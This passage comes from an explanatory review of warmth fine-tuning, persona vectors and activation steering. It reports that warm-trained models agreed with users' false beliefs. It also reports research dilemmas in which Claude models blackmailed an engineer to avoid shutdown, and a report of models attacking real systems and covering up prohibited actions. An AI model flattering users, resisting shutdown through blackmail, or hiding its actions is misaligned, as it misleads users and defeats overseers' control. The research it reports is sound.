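Adjusted for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages for plain questions. The gap widened when the user's message had emotional content. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. In the paper's example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

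Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. So general damage from fine-tuning doesn't explain the errors. Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

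In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models' loss of accuracy therefore came from what they learned rather than from fine-tuning itself. The researchers acknowledge that warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the errors. They suggest that warmth in human writing often goes together with softening or avoiding the truth, and that training a model on a warm style also brings out this tendency.

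Asking for warmth in a system prompt also raised error rates, though by less and not as consistently. When users stated false beliefs, the increase reached 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama. So warmth itself seems to be part of the problem, however a developer produces it. The smaller effect would favour prompting only if the prompted models were as warm as the trained ones.

Thousands of examples can convey a manner that no instruction describes completely, but the model may also learn things from them that nobody intended to teach. The study weakens the case for fine-tuning in this respect, because the models became less accurate even though the rewritten replies were supposed to keep the facts unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues propose adding examples of people who disagree warmly, such as skilled therapists, but have not yet shown that this works.

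### Persona vectors

A developer who trains a model for warmth would want to know whether the model is also becoming more sycophantic. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to check. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method automatically computes a difference-in-means vector for a trait from only a plain-language description.

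Comparing a model's projections on the vector before and after fine-tuning could reveal a shift that ordinary tests miss. Steering with a negative strength can suppress a trait that training introduced. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions of a standard personality model, and found they could combine the vectors to set several traits at once.

As Maiya and colleagues note, Chen and colleagues found that the more strongly a trait is suppressed at run time, the lower the model scores on general tests such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Chen and colleagues also tried an alternative, steering during fine-tuning. To prevent a trait this way, one adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait while the model trains and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fitting the training data requires less change to the weights. Suppose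 that a model's activations normally have a projection of 2 on a sycophancy direction, and that fitting a set of warm replies requires a projection of 6. Ordinary training has to change the weights enough to supply the missing 4. If the added vector supplies it, the model can fit the replies without that change, and the projection returns to 2 once the vector is removed.

Real training won't separate the traits as neatly, especially if warmth and sycophancy share much of their direction. But the finished model runs without the vector, so it avoids the damage that steering does directly on every run. Any remaining damage would have to come from what the weights learned while the vector was applied during training.

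Prompts during training can use the same principle in reverse. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic placed an instruction to be ruthless before examples of good behaviour. Training with this instruction reduced misbehaviour more than training without it, presumably because the weights had to change enough to overcome the instruction.

### How far trained character carries over

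No training set covers every situation in which people will use a model. Kutasov and colleagues studied how models behave in situations their training set doesn't cover, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means. In one, the model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The rates below are for Sonnet 4, averaged over three kinds of dilemma, and training set sizes are in tokens.

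| Further training | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that discuss ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of a model behaving well in nearly the same situation made surprisingly little difference. Training on replies that gave good reasons for behaving well worked much better. To get these replies, the researchers added an instruction about values to the system prompt, then removed it before training.

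The last row is the most striking because its training data look so unlike the test. In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks, whereas in the test the model has to act. The quality of this data mattered more than the quantity. Claude had rewritten every reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this rewriting the rate was 19%.

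Low scores on the dilemmas did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit, where the model trained on advice did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on such dilemmas, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. A developer who tests a cheerful model only on conversations like those in its training set could likewise miss misbehaviour in other situations.

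Training on documents also carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The researchers had a model write texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then trained on these as ordinary text. None of the stories was about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. For teaching what the constitution contains, documents worked better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and training reinforces those that earn a high reward.

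Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team now spends much of its time investigating why models misbehave, including cases in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions.

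The two accounts are compatible, since Lindsey describes what tends to happen and Kutasov and colleagues describe what can happen when the training goes well. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training carried over badly. Their successes came after many rounds of improving the data, mostly on two models that are now old, and they state that their tests cover only some of the ways a model can go wrong.

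Some of their results also show that a trained character can be narrow. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" They had apparently learned some of the material as facts about a character called Claude, which they did not always apply to themselves.

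It is hard to predict whether a change made by fine-tuning will spread too little or too far. Good conduct learned in one kind of dilemma mostly didn't carry over to other kinds, while training on a warm style affected answers to medical questions, and training on insecure code made models malicious in unrelated conversations. It is also unclear whether changes in mood spread the way changes in ethics do. Maiya and colleagues tested their characters only in short chats, and a company that trains a cheerful assistant would also need to test it in long conversations, under another name, and on tasks where it acts by itself.

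## Does steering work reliably across inputs, tasks and models?

Like fine-tuning, steering may appear to work in one test but fail elsewhere. Panickssery and colleagues reported how much steering changed the average probability of an answer, which can rise even if the probability falls on many individual inputs. Someone who steers a chatbot towards cheerfulness needs the vector to work in every conversation, under any system prompt the developer has written, and would also like the method to work on the next model.

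### Measuring the effect on each input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied these questions with difference-in-means vectors. Each of their test questions had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that did not. From the logits, the token scores that a model turns into probabilities, the researchers measured how far the model leaned towards the behaviour as

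*m* = logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer

The two answers are equally likely at *m* = 0, and the matching answer gets 88% of their combined probability at *m* = 2.

They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to *m* against the strength *α*. The slope of that line is the steerability. With strengths spread evenly around zero, it equals

(sum of *α* × *m*) / (sum of *α*²)

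A slope of 1 means that each extra unit of strength adds 1 to *m*. The following example has three inputs and three strengths.

| Input | *m* at *α* = −1 | *m* at *α* = 0 | *m* at *α* = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For input A the formula gives (3 + 0 − 1) / 2 = 1. The average slope is about 0.33, so the vector seems to work, but it moves input C the wrong way. Increasing *α* would not help, because doubling it moves C twice as far in the wrong direction.

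Steering can also have a positive or negative slope without changing the model's answer. With *α* = 1, the matching answer's share of the probability rises from 12% to 27% on input A, but the other answer is still more likely. On input C, the matching answer's share falls from 73% to 62%, and it remains the more likely answer. The share of inputs that move the wrong way therefore doesn't measure how often steering changes a matching answer to a non-matching one.

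### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets, mostly about personality and opinions, and two older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They computed each vector from 40% of a dataset and tested it on another 50%. On questions about corrigibility, most slopes were close to a high median. In some other datasets, the slopes formed two clusters, and sometimes one cluster was below zero. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

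The answer format caused part of the variation between inputs. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was A and others when it was B, even though the researchers had randomised the letters, which should have cancelled them out of the vector. "Yes" and "No" had similar effects. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, since free text has no answer letters, but free text could have biases of its own that are harder to spot.

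In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the same Llama model with 36 datasets, a steering strength of 1 and 500 test questions per dataset. Steering pushed the answers to about a third of all questions away from the intended behaviour. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

### Changed prompts

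Tan and colleagues tested whether steering vectors still work when the prompt changes. They added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question, and steered with vectors computed from the original prompts. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were mostly easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the slopes, and the slopes were lower on average under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen.

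The formula of Bigelow and colleagues adds the effects of prompts and steering in the log odds. Since *m* is the log odds of one answer against the other, under this formula a prompt should shift *m* without changing the slope. The lower slopes suggest that the formula is only approximate, at least when the prompt contains instructions rather than examples.

Steering vectors transferred better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and transfer success), but it is inconvenient because people usually steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

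### What predicts failure

Braun and colleagues first suspected that the prompts used to compute the vectors made steering unreliable. They tried seven kinds, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. All seven raised the average *m*, and none was clearly best. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites a later finding that changing only the source of the activations can change whether steering works, so the choice of prompt may matter more in other settings.

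Agreement between the contrast pairs was a better predictor. Suppose that the differences within two pairs are (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their average is (3.5, 3.5), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with it. If the differences are instead (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average is (3, 0) and the cosine similarities are only 0.6. The second coordinate matters to both inputs, but it cancels out of the average because its signs are opposite. Braun and colleagues found larger effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way in datasets with higher agreement.

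Steering also worked better where the activations of matching and non-matching answers overlapped less. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

‖*v*‖² / (*s*⁺ + *s*⁻)

Here *s*⁺ is the average squared distance of the matching activations from their own average, and *s*⁻ is the same quantity for the other activations. In the toy example that gave *v* = (3, 4), both are 2, so the ratio is 25 / 4 = 6.25. If the activations were twice as far from the same averages, the ratio would fall to 1.56.

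Across 38 datasets, the correlation between the ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each of six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. In artificial data with a known true direction, a high ratio mostly meant that the computed vector was close to that direction. Developers can therefore use the ratio to identify likely failures before steering, though so far only for multiple-choice questions. The overall correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation in steerability unexplained.

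Researchers still disagree about the cause. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that one fixed direction is too simple for behaviours that a model represents nonlinearly. Tan and colleagues also considered, as possible causes, poor datasets and behaviours that people give one name but the model treats as several. Low agreement between pairs would fit any of these explanations.

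### Other models

Tan and colleagues found that mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models they tested (a rank correlation of 0.769), and concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences in how well steering worked. But they used different methods from Tan and colleagues, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

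One of these methods adds a function vector, which combines the outputs of selected attention heads, as Davidson and colleagues' vectors did. Another replaces the activation at one layer with a task vector, an activation recorded on a prompt with five examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 word tasks, such as giving antonyms or capitals, and compared the steered model's accuracy with its accuracy when the examples were in the prompt. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which steering recovered more than a given fraction of the accuracy achieved with examples in the prompt.

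| Method | Over 50% recovered | Over 75% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% |

These figures are best cases, because the researchers used the best layer for each combination. Even when they also used the best strength and number of heads, function vectors recovered at most half of the accuracy in about a quarter of cases. One Mistral model needed 128 heads before its vector for capitals worked at all, although the original method assumes that a few heads carry a task.

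They also tested DoLa, which favours factual answers by comparing token probabilities at early and late layers, without adding a vector. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%. It made no difference in Llama 3 8B and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. DoLa's original tests had covered only the first Llama family.

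All these experiments compute a new vector for each model. Moving an existing vector is harder, because the activations of two models have different lengths and axes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a common solution, which runs neutral text through both models and fits a map between their activations:

*h*(B) ≈ *Mh*(A) + *b*

Adding *v* to *h*(A) adds *Mv* to the right-hand side, so *Mv* is the vector to use in model B. Fitting the map needs no labels for the concept, so someone could label examples once and reuse the vector in several models.

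Results on moving steering vectors between models are mixed so far. *VERS* (2026) moved a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to larger ones in the same family. With its strength tuned for each model, the direction shortened reasoning and reduced expressions of doubt at every size up to 235 billion parameters. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of a reply and moved them from a small Gemma 2 model to a larger one, where they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that vectors translated with its best kind of map scored on average 5.6 points lower for faithfulness than vectors computed in the target model itself.

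### Would another autoencoder learn the same features?

Even before any steering, the reliability of sparse features depends on how much they vary with the seed, the number that determines the random weights from which an autoencoder starts training. If the features were natural units of the language model, changing the seed should hardly affect them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the detector weights and once using the feature directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

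Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B were shared between runs, compared with 42% of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear explanations, so a single run misses features that people would understand and might want to use.

Features that matter most to the model reappear more consistently across training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The higher overlap may be due to the smaller model and dictionary, and to a looser test that compared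 only directions.

Switching off stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than switching off unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Explanations of unstable features mentioned word fragments in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable features, which more often represented phrases and broader groups of meanings. A feature for a common mood might therefore be stable, but the researchers did not test moods. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%.

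Two runs can also learn different axes for the same subspace of activation space. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so they share no features under the 0.7 rule. Someone with the second set can still steer along (1, 0, 0) by adding ⅔ of its first direction, subtracting ⅔ of its second and adding ⅓ of its third. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different runs occupied largely the same subspaces.

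Everyone who downloads the same published autoencoder gets the same direction for a given feature. Someone who trains a new autoencoder, however, may find that the old feature is missing or split among several others, and have to search for it again. Because features can differ between trained autoencoders, failing to find one for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Contrast pairs give more consistent vectors if there are enough of them. When Braun and colleagues drew fresh samples of 200 to 500 examples in the same format, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. Vectors from samples of 5 to 30 examples varied widely.

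Ordinary quality checks do not reveal unstable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on little data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Both versions still preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference.

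Researchers can make features more stable across training runs by accepting coarser or less accurate autoencoders. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five runs with only 15 features each had a 93.3% match rate. In GPT-2, older autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed activations less accurately than Top-K autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from features that recurred across many runs. This improved stability with little loss of accuracy, but they had to train many autoencoders first.

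### Tests on units found without labels

Most of the evidence on inputs that steering moves in the wrong direction comes from vectors built from contrast pairs, and only some of it applies to other units. A sparse autoencoder is trained without contrast pairs or answer letters, so neither disagreement between pairs nor the letters can explain why one of its features fails. But any fixed steering method adds the same vector to every input, and later layers can respond to it differently each time, so the effect of label-free units should also vary between inputs.

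Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested this directly with 300 sparse features in each of four models. Duan added a feature's direction at the last token of many different texts and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. With Δ*ᵢ* for the change on text *i* and Δ̄ for the average change, the stability of a feature is

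average of |cos(Δ*ᵢ*, Δ̄)|

A value of 1 means the changes always lie along the same line. Duan also tried to use statistics available before steering to predict which features would steer cleanly, meaning consistently and with few side effects. The table shows stability on new texts for the features predicted to steer most and least cleanly.

| Model | Predicted clean | Predicted messy |
|---|---|---|
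| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 |

In the two larger models, a feature's effect depended heavily on the text, and the predictions did not identify more stable features. A cosine of 0.22 corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees. The measure can overstate consistency because it ignores signs, so opposite effects count as consistent. It can also miss a consistent effect on some words because it covers every token. For example, a feature could reliably favour cheerful words while its other effects varied. The models also had different types of autoencoder, so their size may not explain the difference.

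Other tests from 2026 also suggest that steering is unreliable. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), steering single features on multiple-choice questions changed few answers, and in mixed directions. One set of interventions corrected 6 wrong answers but made 14 right answers wrong. The chosen features had somewhat larger effects than random active features at two positions in the prompt, but smaller effects at another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) finds that a single feature rarely provides stable, one-dimensional control. Its effects usually spread over several directions, and a fixed vector may be particularly unsuitable for operations that depend on the prompt, such as copying a name from it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) concludes that such interventions are not yet reliable enough for debugging models.

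Mack and Turner's vectors appear to lack a comparable test, since Mack did not measure how often they moved an answer the wrong way. The closest evidence on emotion comes from Radwan's valence axis, whose effect on generated text depended on the model family.

### Better layers, strengths and units

Defenders of steering reply that many failures come from poor settings. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Look Before You Steer*. For each of a set of sparse features related to refusal, they looked for the smallest steering strength, up to 20, that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, steering worked much more often at a layer about halfway through the network, where 73 of 75 features succeeded, than at one near the end, where 54 of 100 did.

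The strength needed also varied between features, from 2 to 10 at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, so a single setting would be too weak for some and stronger than necessary for others. Features with many close neighbours among the autoencoder's directions tended to need less, presumably because pushing one also pushes the others. This property can be computed without labels or steering, but its rank correlation with the strength needed was −0.55 at best and only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. These features were also more likely than most to respond to steering, because Khan, Channawar and colleagues had selected them with prompts about unsafe requests and mostly kept those that affected the output.

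Choosing layers more carefully can also make the direction of the effect more dependable. With features from *ScopeSAE* (2026), which selects layers for this purpose, steered replies won 62.5% of comparisons when researchers amplified "helpful" features and 35.0% when they suppressed them. For "harmful" features, the figures were 35.7% with amplification and 62.9% with suppression. All four effects went in the expected direction, which no competing method achieved. But even when researchers amplified helpful features or suppressed harmful ones, steered replies won less than two-thirds of comparisons.

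Choosing better units may also help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar features steers better than statistical selection alone, which makes sense if a concept's direction is split among several features. Another option is to choose features by their measured effect on the output. *IDEEA* finds that many attention heads contain no detectable information about the concept, so steering them adds noise and makes the model less useful without changing the behaviour.

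These replies explain many weak effects, but they are less convincing about inputs that move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues chose the best layer by comparing all of them on validation questions, and still found datasets in which nearly half of the inputs moved the wrong way. A higher strength pushes those inputs further in the wrong direction, and reversing the vector would make the other inputs move the wrong way instead. Correcting both groups requires an intervention that depends on the input, such as *IDEEA*'s choice among several directions or the learned edits of ReFT, and both use labelled examples.

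## How steering scores against prompting and fine-tuning on the same test

A steering vector that works on most inputs is still a poor choice if a sentence in the prompt works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, three kinds of fine-tuning and eight kinds of steering on the same test. Each method had to make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies while still answering the user. Prompting scored highest, and sparse features scored less than a fifth as much on average. Most later work on steering has tried to explain or reverse this result.

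### How AxBench works

The researchers steered the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, each at two layers. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists sparse features with descriptions written by language models. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees".

Methods that learn from examples used 144 texts per concept. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 replies that contained the concept. The other 72, which lacked it, were the Gemma model's ordinary replies to other instructions. Generating this data cost about 0.8 cents per concept. For prompting, a language model wrote a short prompt about the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's instruction.

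Each method then had to steer replies to ten ordinary user instructions. The researchers tried 14 strengths for every steering vector, picked the best on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. A model judge, also GPT-4o-mini, gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points on three questions: how well it included the concept (*c*), how well it related to the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it was (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

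3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. The table compares this with an ordinary average, for four invented replies.

| Steering | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Too strong | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

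The harmonic mean gives the unreadable last reply a score of zero, whereas an ordinary average would rate it as highly as the strong one. This penalises strong steering heavily, because a stronger push tends to add more of the concept but lowers the other two scores. In AxBench, raising the strength lowered the instruction score for every method. A method can score well only if some strength brings in the concept without ruining the reply. That seems right for a chatbot, whose replies need to be readable, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether a direction has any effect.

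### The ranking

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
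| Sparse feature, by description | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| Sparse feature, by labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.083 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.001 |

The researchers count LoReFT, the learned edit to activations, as fine-tuning. They ran full fine-tuning only in the smaller model, on just 20 concepts. Their own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering towards it. LAT applies PCA to differences between randomly paired activations.

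Every score above zero is at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of replies steered with sparse features scored zero. At least 76% of replies steered with difference-in-means vectors also scored zero. Prompting's lead was much larger in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, where LoReFT roughly matched prompting.

The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The results match Schouten and Bloem's warning that a direction can classify well and still steer badly. The linear probe was among the best detectors, ranking a text with the concept above one without it 94% of the time, but it was second to last at steering. Using labelled examples to choose sparse features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made their steering slightly worse.

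AxBench did not test single neurons or Mack and Turner's search, so it provides little evidence about those label-free methods. The sparse features it tested were label-free only in training, since each came with a description.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute much of the poor result for sparse features to how people choose them, which is usually by the texts that activate a feature rather than by its effect on the output.

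Their output score measures that effect. They first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activations into token scores, and list the 20 tokens that the feature favours most. They then run the model on the words "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and look at the listed token that now ranks highest. With *p* for its probability, *r* for its rank and *V* for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the output score is the increase that steering causes in

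(1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

The first factor is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, so the score is roughly the probability that the steered model gives to one of the words the feature most promotes. Computing the score takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

Features that respond to particular inputs were mostly in the first half of the network, features that affect the output were mostly in the last third, and few features did both. A feature in layer 8 that was active on the word "primary" had an output score near zero, and steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 for hair had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

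On AxBench's concepts for the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave the results below.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse features with output score of 0.1 or more | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

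The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report compares their best scores with AxBench's. Their scores with selection were 1.9 times those from their own rerun without selection at layer 20, and 1.2 times at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over AxBench appeared before they selected anything. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge could explain that part.

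Selecting features by score also changes which concepts are included in the average. In a related experiment, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The average for the remaining features covers only concepts that they can steer, while prompting's average covers all 500. If a concept has only a low-scoring feature, the filter doesn't help to steer it and only suggests that the feature isn't worth trying. The score may also undervalue features that change tone without favouring particular words.

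*Steering LLMs?*, which labels features with tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", has the same limitation. For each forum, it keeps up to 50 of the best matches between features and tags. On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, probably because the tags are simpler, so it stayed ahead of the features. The result shows that some sparse features control some topics well, but a user usually starts with a topic and then needs a feature for it.

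### Training the vector on preferences

The trained steering vector came last in AxBench, even though its training maximised the probability of replies that contain the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed two things about this training in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, and the same kind of vector moved close to the top.

AxBench trained the vector at a single fixed strength and then tested it at others. One change Wu, Yu and colleagues made was to draw a strength at random for each training step, so that the vector would work over a range. With this change and the original training objective, the vector scored 0.663 at layer 10 of the smaller model, up from AxBench's 0.072, and 0.788 at layer 20 of the larger model, up from 0.024.

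The other change is a preference objective called RePS. Like DPO, it uses pairs of replies to the same instruction, here one with the concept and one without. For positive steering, training increases

*β* × (log *p*⁺ / length) − (log *p*⁻ / length)

where *p*⁺ is the steered model's probability for the reply with the concept, *p*⁻ is its probability for the ordinary reply, and each length is that of the reply in question. The weight *β* is at least 1 and grows with how unlikely the unsteered model finds the reply with the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues drop DPO's comparison with the original model, which discourages large departures from it, because a reply about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is bound to be a large departure. An earlier objective that kept the comparison scored only about 0.2.

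RePS trains the same vector both to add a concept and to suppress it. For suppression, it removes the vector's direction from the activation wherever the projection is positive, and the training then favours the ordinary reply.

With RePS, the vector's score rose further, from 0.663 to 0.756 at layer 10 of the smaller model and from 0.788 to 0.892 at layer 20 of the larger one. Both gains were useful but much smaller than those from the better handling of strength. The vector now scored higher than prompting on the smaller model but still lower on the larger one.

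### Learning from what a prompt does

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) modelled steering on the effects of prompting. They ran a model on the same reply with and without an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector has the same strength at every token.

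Their method adds a direction *z* by an amount that depends on the activation:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* × ReLU(*w* · *h* + *b*) × *z*

With *w* = (0, 1), *b* = −2, *z* = (0.6, 0.8) and *α* = 1, the activation (2, 1) gives ReLU(−1) = 0 and does not move. The activation (7, 6) gives ReLU(4) = 4 and moves by (2.4, 3.2). The best version trained such an edit at every layer to make the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible.

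At layer 20, this version scored 0.871 in the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 in the larger, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The gain came from stronger expression of the concept, and in the smaller model the replies became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. On a separate test of formatting instructions, the best trained edit narrowly beat prompting in two of four models but scored 14 points lower in the largest, Gemma 2 9B. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 85.7% with the prompt alone to as much as 93.1% when a single-layer edit was added.

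*HyperSteer* (2025) trains one network, on up to 16,000 steering prompts, to produce a vector from a written description of a concept, so new concepts don't need their own training. For concepts outside the training set, these vectors worked better than vectors trained for each concept, but slightly worse than prompting.

The next table compares how much data each method needs for a new concept, and its score at layer 20 of the larger model.

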